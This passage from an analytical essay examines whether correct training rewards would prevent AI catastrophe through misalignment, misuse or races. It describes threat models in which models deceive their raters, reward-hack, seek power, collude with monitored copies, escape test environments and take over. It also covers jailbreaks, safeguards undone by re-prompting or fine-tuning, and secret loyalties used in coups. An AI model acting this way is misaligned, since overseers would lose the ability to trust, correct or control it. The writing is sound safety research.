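Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of 65%, and all six together about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the claims is false. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The DeepMind reviewers suspect that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of claims makes the result too low, since hardly anyone is well enough calibrated to give a claim nearly 100%.

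Correct rewards would mainly affect the claim about difficulty. Carlsmith considers several ways to avoid the difficulty, such as giving systems the right goals, keeping those goals short-term, or building only specialised systems, and finds them all hard. Giving systems the right goals is hard partly because nobody knows how to specify the reward or how to make a system adopt it. Correct rewards would solve the first problem. But a faulty goal leads to power-seeking in the same way whatever made it faulty. The argument therefore still holds if either problem is solved, though its conclusion becomes less probable.

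### Cotra's account of training on human feedback

Ajeya Cotra describes one company training one model, called Alex, on text and then on human ratings across many kinds of task. Cotra assumes that companies are racing each other, that they take only basic precautions against a takeover, and that this training is enough to produce systems that can advance science.

Alex learns to be competent and to look safe to its raters. It becomes a creative planner with long-term goals, and it learns that it is a machine-learning model, how the company trains it, and how its raters think. It behaves well while people are in control. Later the company runs many copies of Alex to automate research, people's control weakens, and the copies take power and defend it.

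Raters make mistakes, so a system that understands those mistakes can score higher by deceiving the raters than by being honest, and training then pushes it away from honesty. With correct feedback, an honest system would score at least as well as a deceptive one, so training would no longer push the system away from honesty. A deceptive system could still arise, because a system that behaved well only to avoid correction would also get perfect scores.

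Cotra doubts that better human feedback would be enough in practice, even combined with more varied training and a requirement that Alex explain its actions. Cotra is more hopeful about changes such as having AI systems debate each other, looking inside the network, and judging Alex's methods as well as its results.

If the ratings stay flawed but Alex's goal generalises faithfully, Alex keeps pursuing high ratings. It then has a reason to take control of the ratings, so the takeover still follows. The reviewers' remark is right in this case, although correct rewards would remove Cotra's best explanation of why training would favour a deceiver.

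### Ngo's three phases

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Richard Ngo describes a scenario in which the two causes matter most at different times. Early on, networks learn to make plans, and the main problem is misspecified reward. Then they start to understand their own situation, which adds the problem of deceptive alignment. Finally, they become too capable for people to supervise, and the main problem is how their goals generalise. Ngo doesn't expect sharp boundaries between these phases.

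Ngo expects the most durable goals to be those that training reinforced in many environments. Some will be values that people meant to teach, such as honesty and obedience. Others will be cheats that work on many raters, such as sounding persuasive or looking busy. Still others will be strategies that are useful almost everywhere, such as gaining information, resources and power.

The power-seeking part of this scenario doesn't need a flawed reward. Correct rewards would stop reinforcing the cheats, but they would still reinforce gathering information and resources, which often helps a system do honest work better. Ngo expects the tendency to seek power to carry over to larger scales, but not obedience, because a more capable system keeps finding new ways around a constraint.

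The reviewers' remark is only half right about Ngo's account, which does need bad generalisation. Without it, the scenario ends with systems that manipulate markets to make money, falsify data to get impressive results, or hide their mistakes to win approval. These harms are serious, but a catastrophe would require another mechanism, such as the seizure of the sensors in Christiano's 2021 story.

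### Systems that want influence

The scenario in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" depends less on flawed rewards than any of the others. Training searches a huge number of possible systems for ones that score well. A system that seeks only influence would score well on nearly every task, because pleasing the people in charge is a good way for a system without influence to gain it. Christiano uses "influence" broadly, to include control of nuclear weapons as well as persuasion.

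As these systems spread, they can eventually gain more influence by disobeying than by obeying. People get warnings, such as an AI-run company that steals the money it manages, but by then depend on the systems too heavily to remove them. Then, at a vulnerable moment such as a war or a natural disaster, one system does something catastrophic. That changes conditions for the others, which fail in turn, and people can't recover control.

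Correct training feedback wouldn't stop this. An influence-seeker gives its overseers what they reward, so better overseers get better behaviour until they lose control. Flawed rewards do make it harder to remove such a system through training, because it can game whatever measure of good behaviour people use. But if systems always adopted the goals that their rewards favoured, there would be no influence-seekers, and only the first part of Christiano's account would remain, in which people get what they measure. This threat model therefore belongs with the ones caused by goal misgeneralisation.

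The weak point of this argument is that training might not find an influence-seeker, even if one would score well. The DeepMind reviewers made this objection in 2022 and added that there was little evidence of power-seeking in AI systems at the time. They also asked why governments wouldn't keep people in charge of the most important infrastructure, such as the armed forces.

### Training with the cheats switched off

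Nobody can run these scenarios twice, once with flawed rewards and once with correct ones. Researchers can do that with a training run.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with models, training code and tasks that anyone can inspect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of Olmo 3, which is fully open, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI has released.

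The models solved programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. One of them let a program exit with a success code instead of solving the problem. A model got up to 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for laying out its reasoning in the right format, so cheating could score as high as a real solution. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats in detail and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention them, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers describing them.

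The institute also ran the same training with the loopholes closed. This control run is an actual case of the counterfactual test, because the rewards become correct, or nearly so, while the model and the rest of the training stay the same. The loopholes can't be the cause of any misbehaviour that appears in both runs.

Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment with six tests from the original study. They found that the original grading had counted confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misaligned, so they replaced it with a stricter judge that flags only clear cases, such as deliberate harm, deception or power-seeking. The table gives the average over all six tests for runs that learned to cheat. The rows labelled "prompt" are the institute's worst cases from that version.

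| Model | Source of the cheats | Average misalignment | "Frame Colleague" test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |

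The results vary more than the averages suggest. In the worst run in the table, the test about framing a colleague contributes nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats but became barely more misaligned. After training on the documents alone, neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat. The researchers also mistakenly ran a version with both the documents and the prompt. It produced some of the most extreme individual answers and the highest average, 14.8% for Olmo 7B, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

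In the version with documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after training with loopholes than after the control run without them, so the flawed reward did make a difference. The evidence is weaker for the first Olmo 7B run, which has the highest score of that version, because the control run also drifted towards misalignment. The documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before either model had received any reward. Anthropic hadn't seen this in its own experiment.

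So a flawed reward for programming can teach a model behaviour that spreads to situations with no programming in them, which is the combination of causes the DeepMind table describes. The effect isn't reliable, though, the models were small by current standards, and the version with documents had only two runs per model. A model that frames a colleague in a written test has shown a bad tendency, but this falls far short of what Carlsmith's fifth claim describes.

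### Same reward, different lesson

Developers can stop a model from learning to cheat by closing the loopholes, or by leaving them open and asking the model to cheat.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples that taught a useful skill and a bad habit together. In one set, the programs passed their tests by cheating. In another, the user always suggested the correct answer to a maths problem, so a model could learn either to do maths or to agree with the user. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt asking for the bad habit, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and removed it after training. In all four settings, the models picked up much less of the bad habit than without the instruction, and nearly as much of the skill.

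Wichers and colleagues think this works because training changes a model only as much as it needs to. A model that already cheats when asked doesn't have to become more inclined to cheat to match the examples. In support of this, the instructions that best got the untrained model to misbehave generally also protected it best, though the correlation was noisy.

Engineers using the method have to know in advance which habit they want to avoid. In the experiments, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and some models became more willing to follow harmful requests. The experiments trained models to imitate example answers, with no reward, but other researchers have reported that the method also reduces cheating under reinforcement learning. But when Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with Olmo 7B, the model learned to cheat under all of them, and the effect on its misalignment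 was unclear.

Inoculation shows that a flawed reward doesn't by itself determine what a model learns. A model that gets the same score for the same program can learn to cheat whenever possible under one prompt and to do what the prompt asks under another. Either correcting the reward or changing the prompt would have prevented the model from learning to cheat. Finding that a correct reward would have prevented a scenario therefore doesn't mean that the reward was the only thing worth fixing.

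One could also say that the new prompt makes the reward correct, since even a well-motivated AI would hard-code the solution if its user sincerely asked for that. On this view, the engineers fixed the mismatch by changing the request to fit the reward. This description is fair, but it applies only to flaws that engineers know about.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep a model from learning to cheat when its reward is flawed. If engineers penalise the cheating that a monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method instead sends the training updates from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which engineers delete after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, deleting these weights also removed cheating that the monitors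 hadn't detected.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into outside systems. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one of these cases, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Hu and colleagues cite it as real-world harm from reward hacking, but calling it reward hacking describes the agent's behaviour without establishing that a flawed reward in training caused it.

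### Aiming at the grader

Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, and one version of Cotra's argument, depend on a system that pursues the reward itself. Alex Turner thought such a system unlikely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking, defined as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so a model that has only picked up well-rewarded habits doesn't count.

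Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants isn't a good test, because a capable model may suspect a trick. So the researchers trained the belief in. They took two copies of a model and gave each one thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature $f$ and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the gap in favour of the grader is

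$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ stands for the grader and $D$ for the other authority. The second authority is there because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please a particular authority. It identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks. They then applied it to OpenAI's o3, using checkpoints that the company had saved at different points during a long run of reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training.

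In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

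A similar trend appeared across 14 sets of programming tasks involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Some of the behaviour is easy to recognise without statistics. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The late copy of o3 noticed this and answered 4.

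These effects are strong, but they cover only a few kinds of task, and the copies of o3 had not been through the safety training that a released model gets. The trend also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

It is also unclear whether flawed rewards made o3 this way, since working out what the grader will reward can raise a model's score even when the grader is always right. One comparison suggests that flawed rewards contribute. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one matter of style was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5. But nobody has repeated o3's training with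 graders that can't be fooled, so there is no control run like the UK institute's.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in a shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a perfect grader wouldn't remove the danger. A reward-seeker may behave well only because it thinks someone is grading it, and nobody can be sure what it will do when the grading stops or no longer influences it. The late copy of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This result is reassuring about correct rewards, but only for situations where the model expects to receive them.

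### Why such traits spread

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking. They draw on evolutionary biology to argue that a habit of thought can spread during training, even if nobody meant to reward it, as long as it tends to accompany success.

Biologists describe this with the Price equation. If $z$ is how strongly an individual shows some trait and $w$ is its number of offspring, the average trait changes from one generation to the next by

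$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term measures selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second measures changes in the trait between parent and offspring. For a language model, attempts at a task take the place of individuals, and the reward determines how much more common each kind of attempt becomes.

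*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation inside a model. The researchers trained the model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They froze the part of the network that computes these features, which removes the equation's second term. The equation's predictions closely matched the changes they measured.

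The reward in this experiment was about as correct as a reward can be, since it depended on whether the answer was right. Features that weren't part of the reward still became more common or rarer, because they happened to correlate with right or wrong answers. Correcting a reward changes which features training favours in this way, but some always will be.

*Physics of RL* applies the same idea to reward-seeking with a deliberately simple mathematical model. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which an AI reasons about its reward, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be its success rates with and without such reasoning. Selection of this kind, in its most basic form, follows

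$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(s_R-s_L).$$

Suppose the AI initially thinks about reward in 1% of its attempts, and that doing so raises its success rate by 20 percentage points. The share of attempts in which it thinks about reward reaches one half after about 23 units of time. If the share starts a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, reaching one half takes about 46 units, only twice as long.

In practice the AI also gets better at the tasks themselves. Once it can do them well without thinking about reward, thinking about reward no longer gives it an advantage and $p$ stops rising. Reward-seeking has to spread before that happens. In the model, more varied tasks help it spread, because an AI that learns to think about the grader in one task may start doing so in others, whereas a trick for one kind of task is often useless elsewhere. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training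 has to be for it to take over. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

This result is uncomfortable because the agent that ran past the coin needed more varied training. If the simple model is right, variety can correct one wrong goal while encouraging another. But the result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and leaves out the possibility that skill at a task also helps a reward-seeker. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously.

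Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). The framework splits the change in any trait during training into separate measurable pressures. They aim to use measurements instead of arguments to predict which traits will spread, so that engineers can address the pressure that produces a bad trait and not just the trait.

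### Fitness-seekers and schemers

A well-adapted AI might want things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the idea to any system that wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to being selected. Such a system might want a high reward on its current task, or to be the model that the company deploys. A schemer, by contrast, wants something that being selected would help it get, such as a world full of paperclips in a hundred years.

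Reward-seeking models and schemers both do well in training, but they pose different dangers. Suppose developers honestly offer a model full control of its own reward inside a sealed container. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even though it knows the developers will then retrain it. A schemer should refuse in order to keep its goals hidden. If developers use a copy of the model to monitor for misbehaviour, a reward-seeking copy will probably report what it sees, because doing so earns it reward, whereas a schemer may protect the copy it is monitoring.

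A reward-seeker is also less likely to attempt a takeover if it cares only about a short task. An AI that gets its reward after an hour's work has little time to disempower humanity. The risk grows if it treats months of work as a single task.

Redwood Research worries mainly about what developers do after they notice a reward-seeker. If they keep training until the warning signs disappear, they may get an honest system, or they may get one whose goal is to remain in use and which therefore hides whatever would get it replaced. Developers in a race may have to choose between using a model they know is misaligned, training away the warning signs, and falling behind. This path to catastrophe differs from Cotra's because people see the problem and go ahead anyway.

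Correct rewards remove the loopholes that give reward-seekers their clearest advantage over honest systems. Aiming to be selected is still an advantage, though, because a system with that aim will do whatever earns reward for as long as its future depends on it.

### Verdicts

Humanity is the principal in this table, and each scenario keeps its own assumptions about what its systems learn. The last column reverses the test by leaving the rewards flawed and assuming that every system keeps pursuing what its reward favoured.

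| Scenario | Correct training feedback | Reward correct everywhere | Does it survive if only the bad generalisation goes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's planner | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Yes |
| Carlsmith's six claims | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Yes, with a lower probability |
| Cotra's Alex | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Yes, because Alex would seize control of its ratings |
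| Ngo's three phases | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Only with a further mechanism |
| Christiano's influence-seekers | Not prevented | Not prevented, since they behave well until people lose control | No |

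## Does catastrophic misuse depend on the reward?

A misused AI system may have learned exactly the right goal and do as it is told, so whether its reward was misspecified depends heavily on who counts as the principal.

### Weapons and coups

A biological attack is one widely discussed route to a misuse catastrophe. Making biological weapons takes expert knowledge, so an AI that supplied it could increase the number of people able to make them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reviews the evidence. Two studies found no significant difference between attack plans from people who had only the internet and plans from people who also had a language model. Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that newer models do help. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry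 and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Most attackers would still lack the equipment and practical skill. But an AGI could by definition do what a group of very capable people can do, and some such groups could cause enormous damage.

Misuse in cyberattacks is further along. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts Anthropic's report, in autumn 2025, of the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a flood of newly disclosed software flaws in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. A cyberattack alone would rarely be a catastrophe, because people can usually restore a network, even if many die first. It is more dangerous as a step towards something else, such as stealing a more capable AI or taking control of an army.

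*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI could make those people unnecessary. A head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The leader of an AI project could give the systems a secret loyalty that no test detects until they are running an army. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could oppose them.

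After such a coup, a few humans would still be in control. It counts as a catastrophe only if "human control" means control by people in general. That is the sensible reading, because everyone else would have lost their say and AI police could make the loss permanent.

### One order, three principals

If the reward correctly matches what the user wants, and the user wants help with a weapon, it trains the system to provide that help. The attack then succeeds partly because the reward was correct, as in the case of the engineer who ordered the blackout. The system would instead be trained to refuse if the reward correctly matched what the public wants, or what a developer who doesn't want the attack wants.

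Misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it, goes against the developer's intent, so a system that helps with it always does something the developer didn't want. But the reward was misspecified only if training scored such help too highly. If training never included such requests, the failure came from how the system generalised.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the general point using a group $A$ whose goals the system shares. Any members of $A$ can use the system against people outside $A$, whose aims the system ignores. If $A$ includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside, so aligned AI isn't dangerous by definition.

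That answers the conceptual argument but leaves a practical problem. People want incompatible things, so somebody has to decide how much weight each person's wishes get in the reward, and whoever decides gains some of the power that a smaller $A$ would have given them. Companies also have a reason to keep $A$ small, because customers pay more for a system that does what they ask.

### What refusal training can do

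Developers teach a model to refuse by giving it dangerous requests and scoring refusals above helpful answers. This is plainly reward specification, since it puts the developer's wishes about harmful requests into the reward. But companies usually train models to be helpful and honest as well as harmless. These parts of the reward can conflict, and an attacker can word a request so that the model helps instead of refusing.

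Even perfect scores cover only the requests that came up in training. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no solution in sight because there are so many possible prompts. Even a reward that was correct everywhere could penalise a jailbreak only after somebody had used it, which is too late if the first use causes the catastrophe.

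Some harmful requests also look the same as harmless ones. A security engineer and a thief may ask the same question about the same flaw, and the right answer depends on what the person asking plans to do. The reward can't supply that information, just as it couldn't show the grid controller which transmission line needed maintenance. For this reason, Shah and colleagues combine refusal training with monitoring and limits on who may use the most dangerous abilities.

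None of this constrains someone who has the weights. They can resume training with their own reward, using the same kind of update the developer used. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite work showing that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite a model's safety training. Even a developer who scored every example correctly may have no influence over what the stolen copy does.

The test keeps people as they are, including what they would do with the weights, so correct rewards from the developer don't prevent this kind of attack. The thief's reward is misspecified from the public's point of view, but correcting it too would mean imagining a thief who rewards the stolen system for public-spirited behaviour, which removes the attacker from the scenario.

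### Months, not years

Some developers publish their models' weights, so attackers don't have to steal them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that these developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains, but is "often easily reversible". DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on another open model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

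Closed models are still ahead of open ones, which gives defenders some time. In July AISI put the lead in cybersecurity at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested Kimi, an open model whose weights came out in November, against Mythos, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks with better defences than AISI's earlier ones. The lead is shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

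These figures are not direct evidence about biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about it from its cyber tests. They do suggest that refusal training in closed models mostly delays misuse. A delay of a few months is useful if the remedy is a software patch, but probably much less useful if it is a vaccine. Attackers may also save money by waiting. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

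Developers can also withhold dangerous knowledge from a model. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This kind of safeguard changes the training data without changing the reward. It should be harder to undo than a habit of refusing, because an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back.

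The remaining measures concern people and hardware. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the task of keeping powerful, aligned AI away from malicious actors. Its proposals include denying such actors large computing clusters, limiting the open release of the most powerful models, and imposing criminal penalties.

### When the culprit sets the reward

Better reward specification is least able to prevent a coup by the people who control the AI. If a president has an AI workforce trained to carry out presidential orders, and it carries out an order to arrest the opposition, the reward has produced the behavior that the person who set it wanted. Matching rewards more closely to the principal's wishes would not help, because they already match.

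This case, in which a company or government acts on its own plan, also falls outside the four areas of risk that Shah and colleagues distinguish. It isn't misuse or misalignment, because both require harm that the developer didn't intend. It isn't a mistake, and it isn't a structural risk if one leader could have prevented it by behaving differently. Harm caused by an employee acting against the company's wishes would still count as misuse.

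If the principal is humanity, a correct reward would train the system to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including its makers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that developers already do something like this, since GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its own designers. But the designers can undo these safeguards more easily than anyone else because they have the weights, the expertise and the computers. A government might also force them to do it.

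So a reward that favors the public interest protects people from a leader only while that leader can't change it alone. If retraining the system takes the agreement of many engineers, or if several institutions can inspect what the system was taught, a would-be dictator again needs accomplices, an obstacle that AI could otherwise remove. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures of this kind, including rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several parties.

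Whether a secret loyalty results from a misspecified reward depends on whose goals the reward is supposed to serve. The insider who added the loyalty rewarded exactly the behaviour they wanted, but those rewards were badly wrong for the company and for the army that buys the system. Replacing the rewards would remove the loyalty, though with the insider still in place, somebody would have to notice them first.

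### Does better alignment make misuse more likely?

If alignment means getting AI to do what someone wants, progress in alignment might also help people who want to cause harm. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) argues this about language agents, which are built around a language model and keep their goals, beliefs and plans in readable text files. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed them partly because people can state a goal in ordinary words, without the difficulty of writing a reward function.

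Yum accepts that language agents make alignment easier, but argues that they must then also make it easier to align an AI to harmful intentions. Armies, governments and criminals have strong reasons to try, and even careless or misinformed people could do damage. Yum concludes that language agents raise the risk of harmful AI and will probably do more harm than good.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a trade-off but rejects the conclusion that alignment does more harm than good. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as surveillance, depend on computer vision and ordinary language models, which will improve whether or not anyone solves alignment. An alignment method should be judged by how much it changes each outcome compared with what would have happened without it. Yum's list also omits catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, which alignment is mainly supposed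 to prevent. Yum's examples of misalignment are mild, such as translation software that garbles a name, whereas people who worry about catastrophe have capable agents in mind.

A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $m$ be the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and $u$ the chance that misuse does if misalignment hasn't already. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=m+(1-m)\,u.$$

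Suppose an alignment method halves $m$ and doubles $u$. If $m$ and $u$ started at 10% and 2%, the total falls from 11.8% to 8.8%, and misuse would have to become more than three times as likely to cancel the benefit. If they started at 1% and 2%, the total rises from about 3% to about 4.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Kirk-Giannini is right that Yum needs such a comparison, but the comparison may not favor alignment.

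Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend a weaker form of the trade-off. They argue that an AI nobody can steer is of little use to a dictator, who needs it to follow a plan over many steps. Current alignment methods are also general-purpose tools. Human feedback can train a model to refuse or to obey, and representation engineering, which alters a network's internal activity, can make a model more or less honest. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback instead of people, makes it easier to train harmful systems.

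They don't think every method has this problem. A system with a goal limited in time and scope may have little reason to seize power, even if the goal is slightly wrong. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's goals stable when it gets strange or hostile inputs, and that stability would also block jailbreaks. The two authors are most confident about social measures, such as slowing competition between developers and having outsiders assess risks before a launch, because these plausibly reduce one danger without increasing the other.

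Robustness has a drawback that they mention only in a footnote. A perfectly robust system can't be redirected, so if its original goal was bad, nobody can fix it. Any AI that chooses to resist misuse has the same problem. A superhuman system determined not to serve a dictator might well succeed, but it would have to resist retraining by whoever held the weights, and it could be wrong about who the dictator was. Many safety researchers want AI to accept correction for this reason. But an AI that always accepts correction will also accept it from someone who steals its weights, so the choice between these dangers remains even if engineers can specify any reward they like.

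### Are misuse and misalignment the same problem?

Richard Ngo thinks the two categories should be merged. He argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, events will look much the same as if the AI had decided to do it unprompted.

Technical work on misuse and misalignment also overlaps. Monitoring an AI for bad behaviour takes much the same tools as monitoring its users. Checking whether a system is deceptively aligned is similar to checking whether someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who in the group is in charge.

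The secret loyalty case strongly supports Ngo. Auditors would use the same tools to look for a secret loyalty whether an insider trained it in or it arose by accident. Ngo is also right that the word "misuse" hides large differences between culprits. Publishing a model's weights may help a terrorist, but a government that builds biological weapons will have capable AI anyway, and in that case open models could help everyone else defend themselves.

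The coalition idea fits the lone attacker less well. Ngo counts terrorist groups as coalitions, but someone who releases a pathogen to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to gain power. More importantly, where the first instruction came from matters to anyone deciding what to fix before the event. If a system seizes a data centre because training gave it the wrong goal, a different reward or more varied training might have prevented it. If a thief retrained the system to do it, better security was needed, and if its owner ordered it, there should have been limits on the owner. Merging the categories makes sense for people watching for an attack in progress, but it would hide where better reward specification can help.

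*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* makes an older objection, that the categories leave out the most common motive. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A leader who launches a system despite knowing the danger fits neither category, because they don't intend destruction but could foresee it.

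### Verdicts

The columns show three choices of principal. The verdicts are the same whether only the training feedback is correct or the reward is correct everywhere, because making the reward correct everywhere doesn't reveal a disguised purpose or stop someone else from retraining the system.

| Pathway | User | Developer | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber attack through a company's own service | Not prevented | Partly prevented, since jailbreaks and disguised requests remain | Partly prevented, for the same reason |
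| The same attack with stolen or openly released weights | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Coup by leaders who control the AI | Not prevented, if the leaders are the users | Not prevented, if the leaders set the reward | Partly prevented, while no leader can change the reward alone |
| Coup through a secret loyalty | Partly prevented, if the buyer can inspect the training | Partly prevented, if colleagues can catch the insider | Partly prevented, if outsiders can audit the system |

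## Could AI systems that each have a correct reward cause a catastrophe together?

A catastrophe could happen even if nobody means any harm and every AI system does exactly what its own principal wants. It could happen if each principal gains by adding a little to a shared danger. The three utilities that cut back their standby plants were in this position. A race between two companies has the same structure and is simple enough to calculate.

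### A race between two well-advised companies

Two companies must each decide whether to race to release a powerful new technology. A company that races gains 8, in whatever units it measures success, but also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100. Each company follows the advice of an AI adviser whose reward is correct for that company.

Five extra percentage points of risk lower each company's average result by 5. If only one company races, it gets 8 − 5 = 3, while its rival gets −5 because it bears the same risk without the gain. If both race, each gets 8 − 10 = −2. The table shows one company's average result.

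| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company holds back | 0 | −5 |
| This company races | 3 | −2 |

Racing leaves a company 3 better off whatever the other company does, so both advisers recommend it. Both companies then get −2 and a 10% chance of disaster, when they could have had 0 and no risk. Neither adviser made a mistake. Each would have to recommend racing even if it explained the whole table to its company, because a company controls only its own share of the risk.

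Suppose both advisers instead have a reward that is correct for everyone, here the two companies together. When one company races, it gains 8 but each company loses 5, a net loss of 2 between them, so both advisers recommend holding back and the risk disappears. This works only if both advisers have that reward. If only one company has such an adviser, that company gets −5 while its rival gets 3, so it has an obvious reason to go back to an adviser that serves it alone.

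The same trap can catch any number of companies. Let $n$ be the number of companies, $g$ the gain from racing, $p$ the risk that each racer adds, and $L$ the loss to each company. Racing pays a single company if $g>pL$, and it harms the group if $g<npL$. The trap therefore exists whenever

$$pL<g<npL.$$

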